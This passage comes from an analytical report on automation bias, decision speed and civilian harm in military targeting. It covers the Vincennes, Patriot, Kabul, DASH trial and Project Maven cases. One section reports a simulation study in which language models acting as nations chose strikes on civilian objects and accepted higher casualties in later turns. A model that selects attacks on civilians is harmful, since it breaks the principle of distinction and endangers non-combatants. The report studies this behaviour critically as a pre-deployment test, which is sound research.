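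Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first repeated the false account in public, describing a fast, diving aircraft outside the normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found that the aircraft was climbing inside the corridor.

Fogarty found no negligence by American personnel and said Aegis had worked as designed. He also concluded Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser for failing to check it. Crowe thought the altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft kept approaching and did not answer warnings. He put most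 of the blame on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a battle. The Secretary of Defense had the censure withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He gained about a minute and a half of that by letting the aircraft approach from 20 miles to 10. As it approached, it climbed almost 3,000 feet, which was good evidence against an attack, yet the reports he received became more alarming. Another minute might well not have corrected the error, since the same people would still have been fighting the gunboats.

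Several more minutes could have brought in new evidence. Fogarty considered a visual check the only positive way to distinguish an airliner from a hostile aircraft, and no American fighter was close enough to make one. The regional commander, who approved the engagement, had no live data link and no time to verify the ship's reports. But checking the altitude readout would have taken a second or two, so part of the failure came from how the crew used the time it had.

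### Tactical Decision Making Under Stress

Fogarty recommended research into stress on crews of highly computerised warships, and Crowe wanted displays that separated crucial information from the rest. The Navy studied both subjects in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme, which McCarthy, Johnston and Paris trace to the Stark as well as the Vincennes. Because the Stark's crew had failed to stop a real attack, teaching crews to hesitate would not have been enough. The Navy needed them to tell dangerous aircraft from harmless ones more reliably in the same few minutes.

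*Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Program Study* (Riffenburgh, 1991) describes a joint effort by Navy centres in San Diego and Orlando. Researchers gave teams air-defence scenarios in a simulated control room like an Aegis cruiser's. They varied the teams' workload and how ambiguous the aircraft were, and recorded what each member did. This gave them a baseline for how performance worsened, which they could use to test new displays and training.

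Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that, in the baseline tests, the systems then in use served even experienced officers badly in tense scenarios close to shore. The researchers therefore built a prototype around two ways experts tend to decide. In recognition-primed decisions, an officer recognises a familiar kind of situation and knows from experience what to do. In explanation-based reasoning, the officer looks for a story that accounts for the evidence. Both are fast and often work, but on the Vincennes a familiar story about an attacking F-14 accounted for almost everything except the altitude and the transponder code.

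The prototype combined data that officers had previously pieced together themselves. In a small experiment, teams that had it alongside their usual equipment needed less discussion to clarify the situation, identified more critical contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These results suggest that better displays can help a crew judge better without giving it more time, which supports the case made by the makers of today's targeting software. However, a simulation cannot reproduce the fear of dying, and an officer who knows that researchers are watching may check a readout that he would ignore in battle.

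Training produced less clear results. In one experiment, contractors taught teams techniques for coordinating and adapting under pressure, then tested them in high-stress and low-stress scenarios. The training changed performance significantly, but the findings about stress were inconclusive. After the programme's first seven years, Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, were still planning how to study training and decision support together. TADMUS tested teams with displays that organised sensor data, while the experiments in the next section test how people respond to advice from a machine.

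### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The next day, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

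The crews' main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and they were also allowed to defend themselves against missiles that home in on radar. They were not assigned to shoot at aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reports that the system classified friendly aircraft as each kind of missile. An operator who believed the label had good reason to fire quickly, because a real missile could have killed the crew or the people they were protecting.

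The panel concluded that the Patriot batteries were operated in the wrong way for this war. The batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Both made sense for the mass missile attacks the designers had in mind, when a crew might have no time to examine each track. But in 30 days the Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

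With so many friendly flights, even very accurate software would have raised false alarms. If it had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been for friendly aircraft. This calculation understates the chance of error, because several of the roughly 60 batteries could observe the same flight. The panel estimated that there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft.

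Two safeguards that might have caught these errors were weak. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Data from other air-defence radars might have shown that a supposed missile was an aircraft, but the links for sharing and matching it were inadequate. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak connection to its own battalion headquarters.

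The Defense Science Board's public summary gives no figure for how long operators had to intervene. A British military inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. That is less than Rogers had, but enough to ask another unit a question if the connection works. Without a connection, another minute would mostly have given the crew more time to look at the same wrong label. The Defense Science Board panel recommended more operator control, better identification, shared data and safe corridors for returning aircraft. More control would have helped little if operators still had only the software's label to go on.

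Stewart and Hinds, the ICRC advisers, cite the fact that operators were trained to trust the software as a warning about automation bias. But this training makes the incidents weaker evidence of a natural human bias, because the operators were doing as they had been taught. It also means that an army can train soldiers to overtrust software, even if they would otherwise be sceptical.

There is also a case for the automatic mode. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The panel judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and no missile caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A slower procedure might have spared the airmen but let a missile through. This argument for speed is weaker for most strikes on buildings, where waiting an hour seldom exposes the attacker to immediate death.

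The Vincennes and Patriot crews also made opposite errors in trusting their systems. The Vincennes crew believed a wrong altitude although Aegis had the right one, while the Patriot crews accepted a wrong classification from their software. Telling people to trust the machine more would have helped on the ship and made things worse in Iraq. In both cases, nobody had the job of making a quick check against a second, independent source.

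### Tactical patience in Afghanistan

Ground wars usually give commanders more choice about when to attack. In Afghanistan, American and allied forces tried to use that choice to protect civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski describe how the results were measured. Their employer, CNA, advised the international force in Afghanistan, so they are partly assessing their own organisation's work.

Civilian casualties from foreign operations rose between 2006 and 2009, and the head of US Central Command called the issue "toxic". The casualties threatened the war's aims and strengthened support for insurgents. In late 2008 the international force began recording the incidents, originally so that its press officers could answer accusations. Staff kept a spreadsheet with the date, place, unit, type of operation and number of civilians harmed. In 2009 a CNA-led team combined these data with operational records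 and information from outside groups, when available, to find out how the harm happened.

Commanders then issued a revised directive to limit air strikes on residential compounds and other places where civilians were likely to be, along with new guidance on the use of force at checkpoints. The approach also included tactical patience. Stewart and Hinds quote guidance on preventing civilian casualties that tells soldiers "the longer you wait and observe the more you will know". A unit facing suspected fighters in a house could keep watching, surround the house or leave, instead of bombing it at once.

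Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year and continued to fall. Total casualties can fall simply because a force fights less, so they also tracked the rate of harm per operation, which for air strikes is the share that harmed civilians. That rate also fell wherever they could measure it, so less fighting probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The records also showed that after the directive, crews took more care with houses but still struck groups of people outdoors, because commanders were not applying the order's intent consistently. Clearer guidance followed and casualties from air strikes fell. Other strikes began when troops under fire called for help but continued after the danger had passed. By then crews had time for the stricter checks required for a planned attack, but they skipped them.

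Second strikes on the same place caused harm for a similar reason. When the first strike had not achieved its aim, crews sometimes attacked again without an adequate new estimate of who was there, and hit people who had come to help the wounded. Because the first strike had brought more civilians to the place, somebody had to look again and revise the estimate, and waiting alone would not have prevented the harm.

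These findings are stronger evidence about speed than expert opinion is, but they do not isolate the effect of patience. The force introduced many measures at roughly the same time, and no comparable group of units kept the old rules. Fighting also changes with the seasons, the number of troops and the enemy's tactics, and Lewis and Ilachinski caution that the rate depends on such conditions. The casualty records had errors, which CNA periodically corrected. In January 2011 the rates for several types of operation rose. CNA alerted headquarters, and the rates fell again after commanders made changes. This suggests that monitoring may work, although an unusually bad month is often followed by a better one anyway.

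The effect on military results is less certain. Lewis has argued elsewhere that forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian harm without becoming less effective or increasing their own casualties. The 20 percent figure does not show this, because it counts only civilians. Commanders believed that civilian deaths helped the insurgents, so restraint might plausibly have had military benefits. But some fighters probably escaped while troops waited, and nobody can count the attacks they later carried out.

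### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. Intelligence warned of another attack and mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

Drone operators followed one such car for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation and spent the day running errands with colleagues. The people watching thought he was preparing a bombing. They saw him receive a computer bag, which seemed significant because the airport bomber had reportedly carried explosives in one. When he drove into the courtyard of his home, they fired a missile. The Pentagon first claimed it had stopped an imminent attack, but admitted its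 mistake on 17 September.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed errors in carrying it out, poor communication, and confirmation bias, which is the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. Once the team had linked the car to the plot, they saw the driver's stops and the bag as further evidence.

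Long surveillance can make this error worse, because a team can become more confident each hour without gaining any real evidence. In an invented example, the odds that a particular white Corolla carries a bomb are 1 to 100, and analysts watch its driver do ten ordinary things that an aid worker is just as likely to do as a bomber. The odds should stay at 1 to 100. If the analysts instead treat each action as twice as likely from a bomber, the ten actions multiply the odds by 1,024, and they will conclude that a bomb is about ten times as likely as no bomb.

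The team also thought it was working to a deadline. If the car had been carrying a bomb, waiting could have let it reach the crowds and soldiers at the airport. Tactical patience is easiest when delay carries little risk, but here the team believed delay might kill many people. That made it harder to spend time on other explanations, although nobody had properly tested the identification on which the danger depended.

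The head of Central Command afterwards explained the error by saying that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life". Stewart and Hinds use his remark to argue for slower decisions. The surveillance had lasted eight hours, but following one car for a day teaches analysts little about who lives at each address and what normally happens there. Several days of watching the home could have shown children coming out to meet the car. More hours of following the driver might only have given people who were already sure he was a bomber more errands to find suspicious.

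Said recommended ways to counter confirmation bias, such as having people in the strike team whose task is to question its conclusions. Such a person might have asked what an aid worker's day would look like from above, and how it would differ from what the team was seeing. Asking this takes little time, but a commander has to leave enough time before the strike for the answer to change the decision.

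Said also found that the video showed a child at the compound about two minutes before the missile launch, though he thought it was easy to miss in real time. Lewis and Ilachinski want software to detect this kind of detail. They used the Kabul strike as a test case and concluded that several of their proposed tools might have helped avert it. They chose the case knowing what had gone wrong, so the test shows which errors software could target but not how often it would catch them. An alert about a child could have stopped the launch if someone had acted on it within two minutes. It would not have corrected the belief that Ahmadi was a bomber, and the team might have kept following him until no child was in view.

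## Experiments on military judgement with machine advice

Experimenters can measure how often people accept bad advice from a machine by giving hundreds of people the same wrong answer. Accident investigators cannot, because they study only cases that went wrong. Experiments can also measure algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable. Civilians can also die because of this tendency, for example if an analyst dismisses a correct alert that a family is in the building.

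### West Point cadets and the public

In 2022 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They used representative samples in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and samples of city dwellers in China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture was friendly or hostile, then could change their answer after hearing from an adviser. They changed it more often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. Automation bias also varied with knowledge of AI, in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. Only 25 of the 9,000 correctly answered both questions in a quiz about AI.

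Members of the public may not behave as soldiers do, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets who were taking a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny bonus on their course mark. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

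Participants learned to recognise aircraft by the taper of their wings and the shape of their wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they classified ten aircraft under time limits of ten or seven seconds, with some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was correct.

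Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the right answer. Cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds analysed, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These figures include rounds with correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. For rounds with wrong advice, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI predicted rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. The cadets' rate is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1 percent.

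The cadets cared more about how well the adviser had been tested than about whether it was a machine. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds with a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent with one still in testing, but almost equally often for algorithms and human analysts. The paper's summary data give higher switching rates for both groups, so the comparisons are more reliable than the levels. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and preferring tested software is sensible. But the researchers had set the advice to be right or wrong regardless of the label, and the cadets could not check whether the label was true. An army that exaggerates how well it has tested its software could therefore mislead even careful officers.

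The same study's figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, far above the rates for automation bias. But they counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice, which probably includes people whose first answer was already right. They describe the analysis as limited to rounds in which the algorithm disagreed with the participant. However, it has 1,592 rounds, and 702 people doing five easy rounds each, about 45 percent of them with algorithmic advice, would produce only about 1,580 rounds with such advice, including those where the two agreed. If the analysis includes rounds where they agreed, the aversion figures overstate distrust, and the automation bias figures are too low because someone who had already chosen the wrong answer could not switch to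 it.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that cadets did better because of their training at West Point, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets also identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is close to chance. People who can do a task themselves need advice less. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The two groups also took part three years apart, during which time chatbots became common, and the cadets all attended one country's academy. Giving extra training to a random half of the cadets would test more clearly whether training helps.

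### Simulated drone strikes

Machine advice had a much larger effect when people had to rely on memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran a simulated drone mission with a non-military sample of 135 people. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 650 milliseconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which one it had carried. After a humanoid robot gave its opinion, they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

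The robot agreed with the participant in half the rounds, at random. Its script included a warning that it could be wrong and that the decision belonged to the participant. The researchers also reminded participants that errors could kill children.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases and reversed the decision about firing implied by their first answer in 61.9 percent. When it agreed, they almost always kept their answer. Overall, 72.1 percent of first answers were correct, but accuracy after a disagreement was 53.8 percent. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. In a second experiment with on-screen robots, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one, and again reversed most of their decisions when a robot disagreed.

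These figures also allow an estimate of how many right and wrong answers people changed. If their first answers were as accurate in rounds with disagreement as they were overall, participants would have started with 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones in every 100 disagreements. After the random advice, they would have abandoned 38 of the right answers, nearly twice as many as the 20 wrong answers they corrected. They had some sense of when they were wrong, since they changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Those who kept their answers had also been more confident at the start.

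Someone who is right 72 percent of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90 percent of the time. The participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was good at the task, and those who rated it as more intelligent deferred to it more. They received no feedback to correct this impression. An analyst may also wait a long time to learn whether a strike killed the right person, or never learn.

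The contrast with the cadets suggests that access to evidence matters a great deal. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could compare what they saw with a guide, while the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' study had only their memory of a briefly shown picture. An analyst who can open the video behind a label is more like the cadets, and one who receives only a threat score is more like Holbrook and colleagues' participants. The two studies also differed in their participants and measures, and the robot had a friendly manner that targeting software may lack. Holbrook and colleagues say that they were not modelling real military procedures.

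### How much the clock matters

Holbrook and colleagues showed the pictures only briefly but let participants take as long as they liked to decide. Most still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. Like the Patriot crews, participants had little to check its advice against, however long they took.

Kahn and colleagues limited the time, but the ten rounds also varied in how much of the aircraft was visible. Their published results do not separate the effect of a shorter time limit from the effect of a less visible aircraft. A cleaner experiment would give people the same pictures and advice and vary only the time limit. It could also give half the people at each time limit access to the original evidence. If extra time helped only those with access, a force would need to provide both time and access. Neither team ran such a test, and the Navy's TADMUS findings on stress were inconclusive.

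### Advice on civilian deaths

Software could also influence how many civilian deaths a commander considers acceptable. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this in which 62 US military cadets spent three months working with an assistant in a simulated command centre. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Both helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and validating targets.

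Each cadet then faced an imaginary war in which millions of people would die, and chose among five ways to divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers, with about six million dead, to sacrificing all the civilians, with about four million dead. The assistant first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. After this advice, 30 of the 62 cadets moved towards that option. They included 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot and 10 of the 21 advised by the human, which are almost identical shares.

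The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians even if more soldiers would be lost. Of the 30 cadets who had already changed their answers, 28 changed them again, and 16 returned to their original answers. Tossell and colleagues recommend that software present competing values side by side, which seems wise because the cadets so readily followed whichever recommendation they had just read.

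A machine that is no more persuasive than a human adviser could still do more harm, because one piece of software could give the same slanted advice to every headquarters, while a human adviser influences only the commanders he or she works with. The experiment is limited as evidence for this worry because no group reconsidered its answer without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because the researchers asked again. The cadets also faced a choice involving millions of deaths, which is far removed from deciding whether to bomb a house with three children in it. Tossell and colleagues did not test the effect of time pressure.

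### The Air Force's DASH trials

The best experimental evidence that armed forces can plan faster without making worse plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In these trials, programmers from companies and the military quickly build prototype software in Las Vegas, and serving personnel try it in simulated battles. Most of these personnel are battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

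Deb Henley, who writes for the public affairs office of an Air Force wing involved in the trials, has published official accounts of them. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first trial, in which the software suggested how crews could respond to something they had found, including by attack, rescue or resupply. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) cover the second. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives the main figures for the third.

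| 2025 trial | Task | People alone | With software, or software alone | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Finding possible, permitted and useful actions | Served as the baseline | Decisions seven times faster; three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2 | Matching aircraft and weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people; a general said not all plans would work |
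| DASH-3 | Planning operations that combine air, sea, space and other forces | About 19 minutes | Under one minute | 48% of human plans workable; 97% for the best software |

In DASH-1, crews worked without the software first and then used it on similar problems, so practice may account for some of their improvement. The quality result also needs to be considered alongside the number of solutions, because if software has the same error rate as people but produces three times as many valid solutions, it also produces about three times as many invalid ones.

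DASH-2 is the clearest example of a machine producing plans quickly that did not all work. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the programme behind the trials, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right sensor for the weather. A planner would immediately notice if a plan assigned tanks to an air mission, but would need to know a good deal about sensors to notice that one could not see through cloud.

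Henley gives a more favourable account, in which the software was as accurate as people after only two weeks of development. Seventy percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 percent. Claude and Henley could both be right if the human planners also produced many unworkable plans.

The number of plans could create work for reviewers. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70 percent were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid. A person who spent one minute on each plan would need five hours to check the 300 for a single problem. Staff would probably look only at the few plans that the software ranked highest, so they might never see a slower one that put fewer civilians in danger.

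DASH-3 gives much stronger support to the claim that planning can be faster without being worse, because the best tool was faster and twice as likely to produce a workable plan. People often forgot or misremembered the roughly 20 pages of briefing material, which the best tool retained in full. This could matter for civilians, since a tired planner may also forget that a building is on the no-strike list.

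In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), however, Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the trials, explains that the comparison was hard on the people. The organisers gave them one hour to solve unfamiliar problems and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. All had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. Meanwhile, the company behind the best tool had adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The published figures compare that tool's 97 percent rate with an overall human rate and do not include separate rates for the other tools.

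Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps in his team's model of battle management. Errors can accumulate over that many steps. If software were right 97 percent of the time at each step, with independent errors that nobody corrected, only about 67 percent of plans would be free of errors. People would catch some of the errors, but that would take time.

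The trials also judged plans by military standards. Ohlund says the DASH-3 software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces, and the evaluators rated plans as viable and tactically valid. The published results contain no measure of civilian harm, and a plan could use the right aircraft, a safe route and ample fuel and still bomb a crowded shelter. DASH-3 shows that software can plan quickly and well by military standards, but not whether civilians would be safer.

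A trial in May 2026 linked three kinds of software so that the output of one became the input of the next. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, says that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking but could complete five or six with the tool. This is only one person's impression, but it describes a team that used the saved time to complete more taskings instead of thinking more about each. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the early data showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was unfinished and he did not say what share of the plans were workable.

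The Air Force held another DASH trial in July 2026. Henley (2026), in *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, says a Space Force member led the crew. The scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the fight, which is a useful test of software that may have learned the old rules. But Henley again gives no figures for planning time or quality, so the 2025 trials remain the best public evidence.

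### How language models treat civilian targets

Toby Drinkall, an Oxford researcher, tested language models against the kind of standard that the DASH results lack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), he had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as nations in a simulated conflict. He ran 90 simulations across three regions of the world. Over several turns, the models chose actions that could include strikes.

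Drinkall measured how often the models attacked civilian objects, which the principle of distinction forbids, and how often they attacked dual-use objects, which have both civilian and military uses. He also assigned strikes a simulated civilian casualty value and recorded the average and maximum values each model accepted.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value was 28.4 for LLaMA and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, that average rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Checking only a model's first few suggestions could therefore make it look safer than it would be later in a crisis.

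Because the models differed, a military's choice of supplier could affect how many dangerous options reach its commanders. The results do not show how many civilians would die, because no human reviewed the strikes. A commander might reject all of these suggestions, or might assume that every option on the list is reasonable, including an attack on a power station. All three models were general-purpose products that had not been adapted for military use, and they are now dated. Drinkall presents the work as an illustration of the risk and a way to test models before deployment, and does not claim to predict how specialised military systems would behave.

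A commander would get more use from a test that scored each plan on both whether it would work and how much it would harm civilians than from DASH or the benchmark alone. The test would be even more useful if it also measured how many bad plans human reviewers caught.

### Serving officers

Researchers have published little about how serving officers respond to wrong advice from a machine. The DASH trials used serving personnel, but their published results cover the speed and quality of planning, not how often people accepted a bad recommendation.

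Paul Lushenko has studied military attitudes to AI. In 2024, he and Robert Sparrow surveyed American cadets about future war. In 2025, he published a conjoint experiment in the US military, a survey that randomly varies the features of a described case to see which ones change people's answers. Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that military respondents trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight" of it. Wood and colleagues cite his 2026 analysis of how AI affects strategic decisions in the US military.

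These findings are mildly reassuring, since officers who want strict oversight may be more willing to provide it. But the findings cover only what people say about AI, and an officer who sincerely agrees in a survey that humans must check every target may still skip a check when 40 targets are waiting.

### From experiments to operations rooms

Cadets may be better or worse than commanders at resisting bad advice. They have grown up with AI and recently studied it, which may help them recognise its limits. Commanders have more experience of intelligence that turned out to be wrong, but may know less about the software and have more reason to keep an operation moving quickly. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with officers in mid or late career. They also suggest testing whole teams, to measure the effect of standing orders to trust a system.

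In the aircraft and drone experiments, participants gave their own answers before seeing the advice. People who have already said "friendly" may be reluctant to change their answer, and Kahn and colleagues reminded participants of their first answer. In a system such as Maven, the analyst usually sees the software's label first and may never form an independent view. The experiments could therefore underestimate how often analysts accept errors. The same procedure could serve as a safeguard if analysts gave their own judgement before seeing the label, at least for a sample of targets. This would take extra time, and the force would have to consider the check worth the delay.

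Wrong advice was also much more common in the experiments than it should be in a working system. People who see many errors have reason to stay alert. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera in a medical informatics journal, cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. More accurate software may still cause fewer errors overall, but its users may become less likely to catch the ones that remain.

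Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. If reviewers accept wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, as the model predicted for cadets, they approve about four of the wrong targets. If they accept it 53 percent of the time, the estimated share of right answers that people abandoned in the drone experiment, they approve about 27. Neither rate should be used as a forecast for a real war, but the large difference between them shows how much the number of errors depends on the conditions in which people review targets.

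The length of the work may be one of those conditions. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and even the demanding DASH-3 session gave participants only an hour for their problems. An analyst who starts a long shift carefully may judge badly after hundreds of targets. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that judgement may be treated as a finite resource. Their argument is philosophical and has no experimental data behind it, but researchers could test it by hiding known errors throughout an eight-hour shift and comparing how many people catch in the first and last hours.

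Participants in these experiments could not kill a real person or face a real attack. Holbrook and colleagues found that participants were less willing to change their answer after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, which suggests that they took the imaginary deaths seriously. Real stakes might strengthen that reluctance and make officers look harder at the evidence. They could also weaken it if officers believe that sparing the people on the screen will get their own soldiers killed.

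## Project Maven in Somalia, Syria and US Army exercises, 2017–2024

American forces were using AI in real operations years before most of these experiments. Project Maven began because drones filmed far more video than analysts could watch. Its first aim, according to Modern War Institute's *Big Data at War*, was to automate the review of that video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* recounts that in December 2017, after six months of development, the team sent its first product to the Middle East, an algorithm that recognised objects in video from the ScanEagle reconnaissance drone.

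A Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur calculated the coordinates of each object the software had marked and put it on a map, which analysts had previously done by hand. Analysts also helped the software learn by correcting wrong labels. General Shanahan, who led the project, hoped this would give analysts "a little bit of time back" at first and eventually a lot, according to a press report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017).

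In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes Project Maven's broader purpose as speeding up targeting by detecting threats, analysing patterns of life and tracking targets. Drawing on Katrina Manson's book about the project, Shabibi reports that in December 2017 Maven reached Iraq, Syria and Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia that housed American special forces. The developers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that the country was "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars.

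### Somalia before and after Maven

Airwars and The Intercept jointly published Shabibi's analysis on 18 November 2026. In The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) writes that there is "no evidence, as advocates claim," that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. He compared Airwars' records for the two years before December 2017 with those for the two years after. The figures in the first three rows below come from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the article by the news site Bot Mutiny. The last row and the final column are calculated from these figures.

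| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Share that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate accounts for the other 19.

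The rise in the death rate is also less certain than the rise in strikes. The shares in the table correspond to about nine harmful strikes out of 64, and at least 31 out of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap about that large roughly a quarter of the time.

The death counts probably include some weakly supported reports. Together they total at least 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, archived in 2025, gives a minimum of 91 for the whole period since 2007. The 91 includes only deaths that US forces have confirmed or for which Airwars rates the reporting as fair. Including every local allegation raises the minimum to 244. Airwars may also have revised its records since then.

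American figures are much lower, with five confirmed deaths on the same archived page, but they are also open to doubt. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and found two credible. The document and remarks by a former special operations commander suggested that the command might be counting all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants.

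Outside scrutiny may also have affected the trend. In 2019, after investigating five strikes in one region, Amnesty International reported credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths. If researchers look harder in later years, recorded deaths can rise even when strikes are no more dangerous.

Shabibi's "no evidence" is a fair answer to the claim that Maven made the Somalia campaign safer. A Palantir spokesperson told him that Maven's "superior technology" was critical to protecting civilians in war, but the figures do not support that claim. They are also not evidence that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shabibi names several other causes and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

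### Looser rules for strikes

In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. According to The Nation's *Death From Above* (2019), Africa Command could now attack anyone it deemed a member of the militant group al-Shabaab, even if that person posed no threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Shabibi adds that the administration let officers lower down the chain of command approve strikes, and that the military began using private contractors more.

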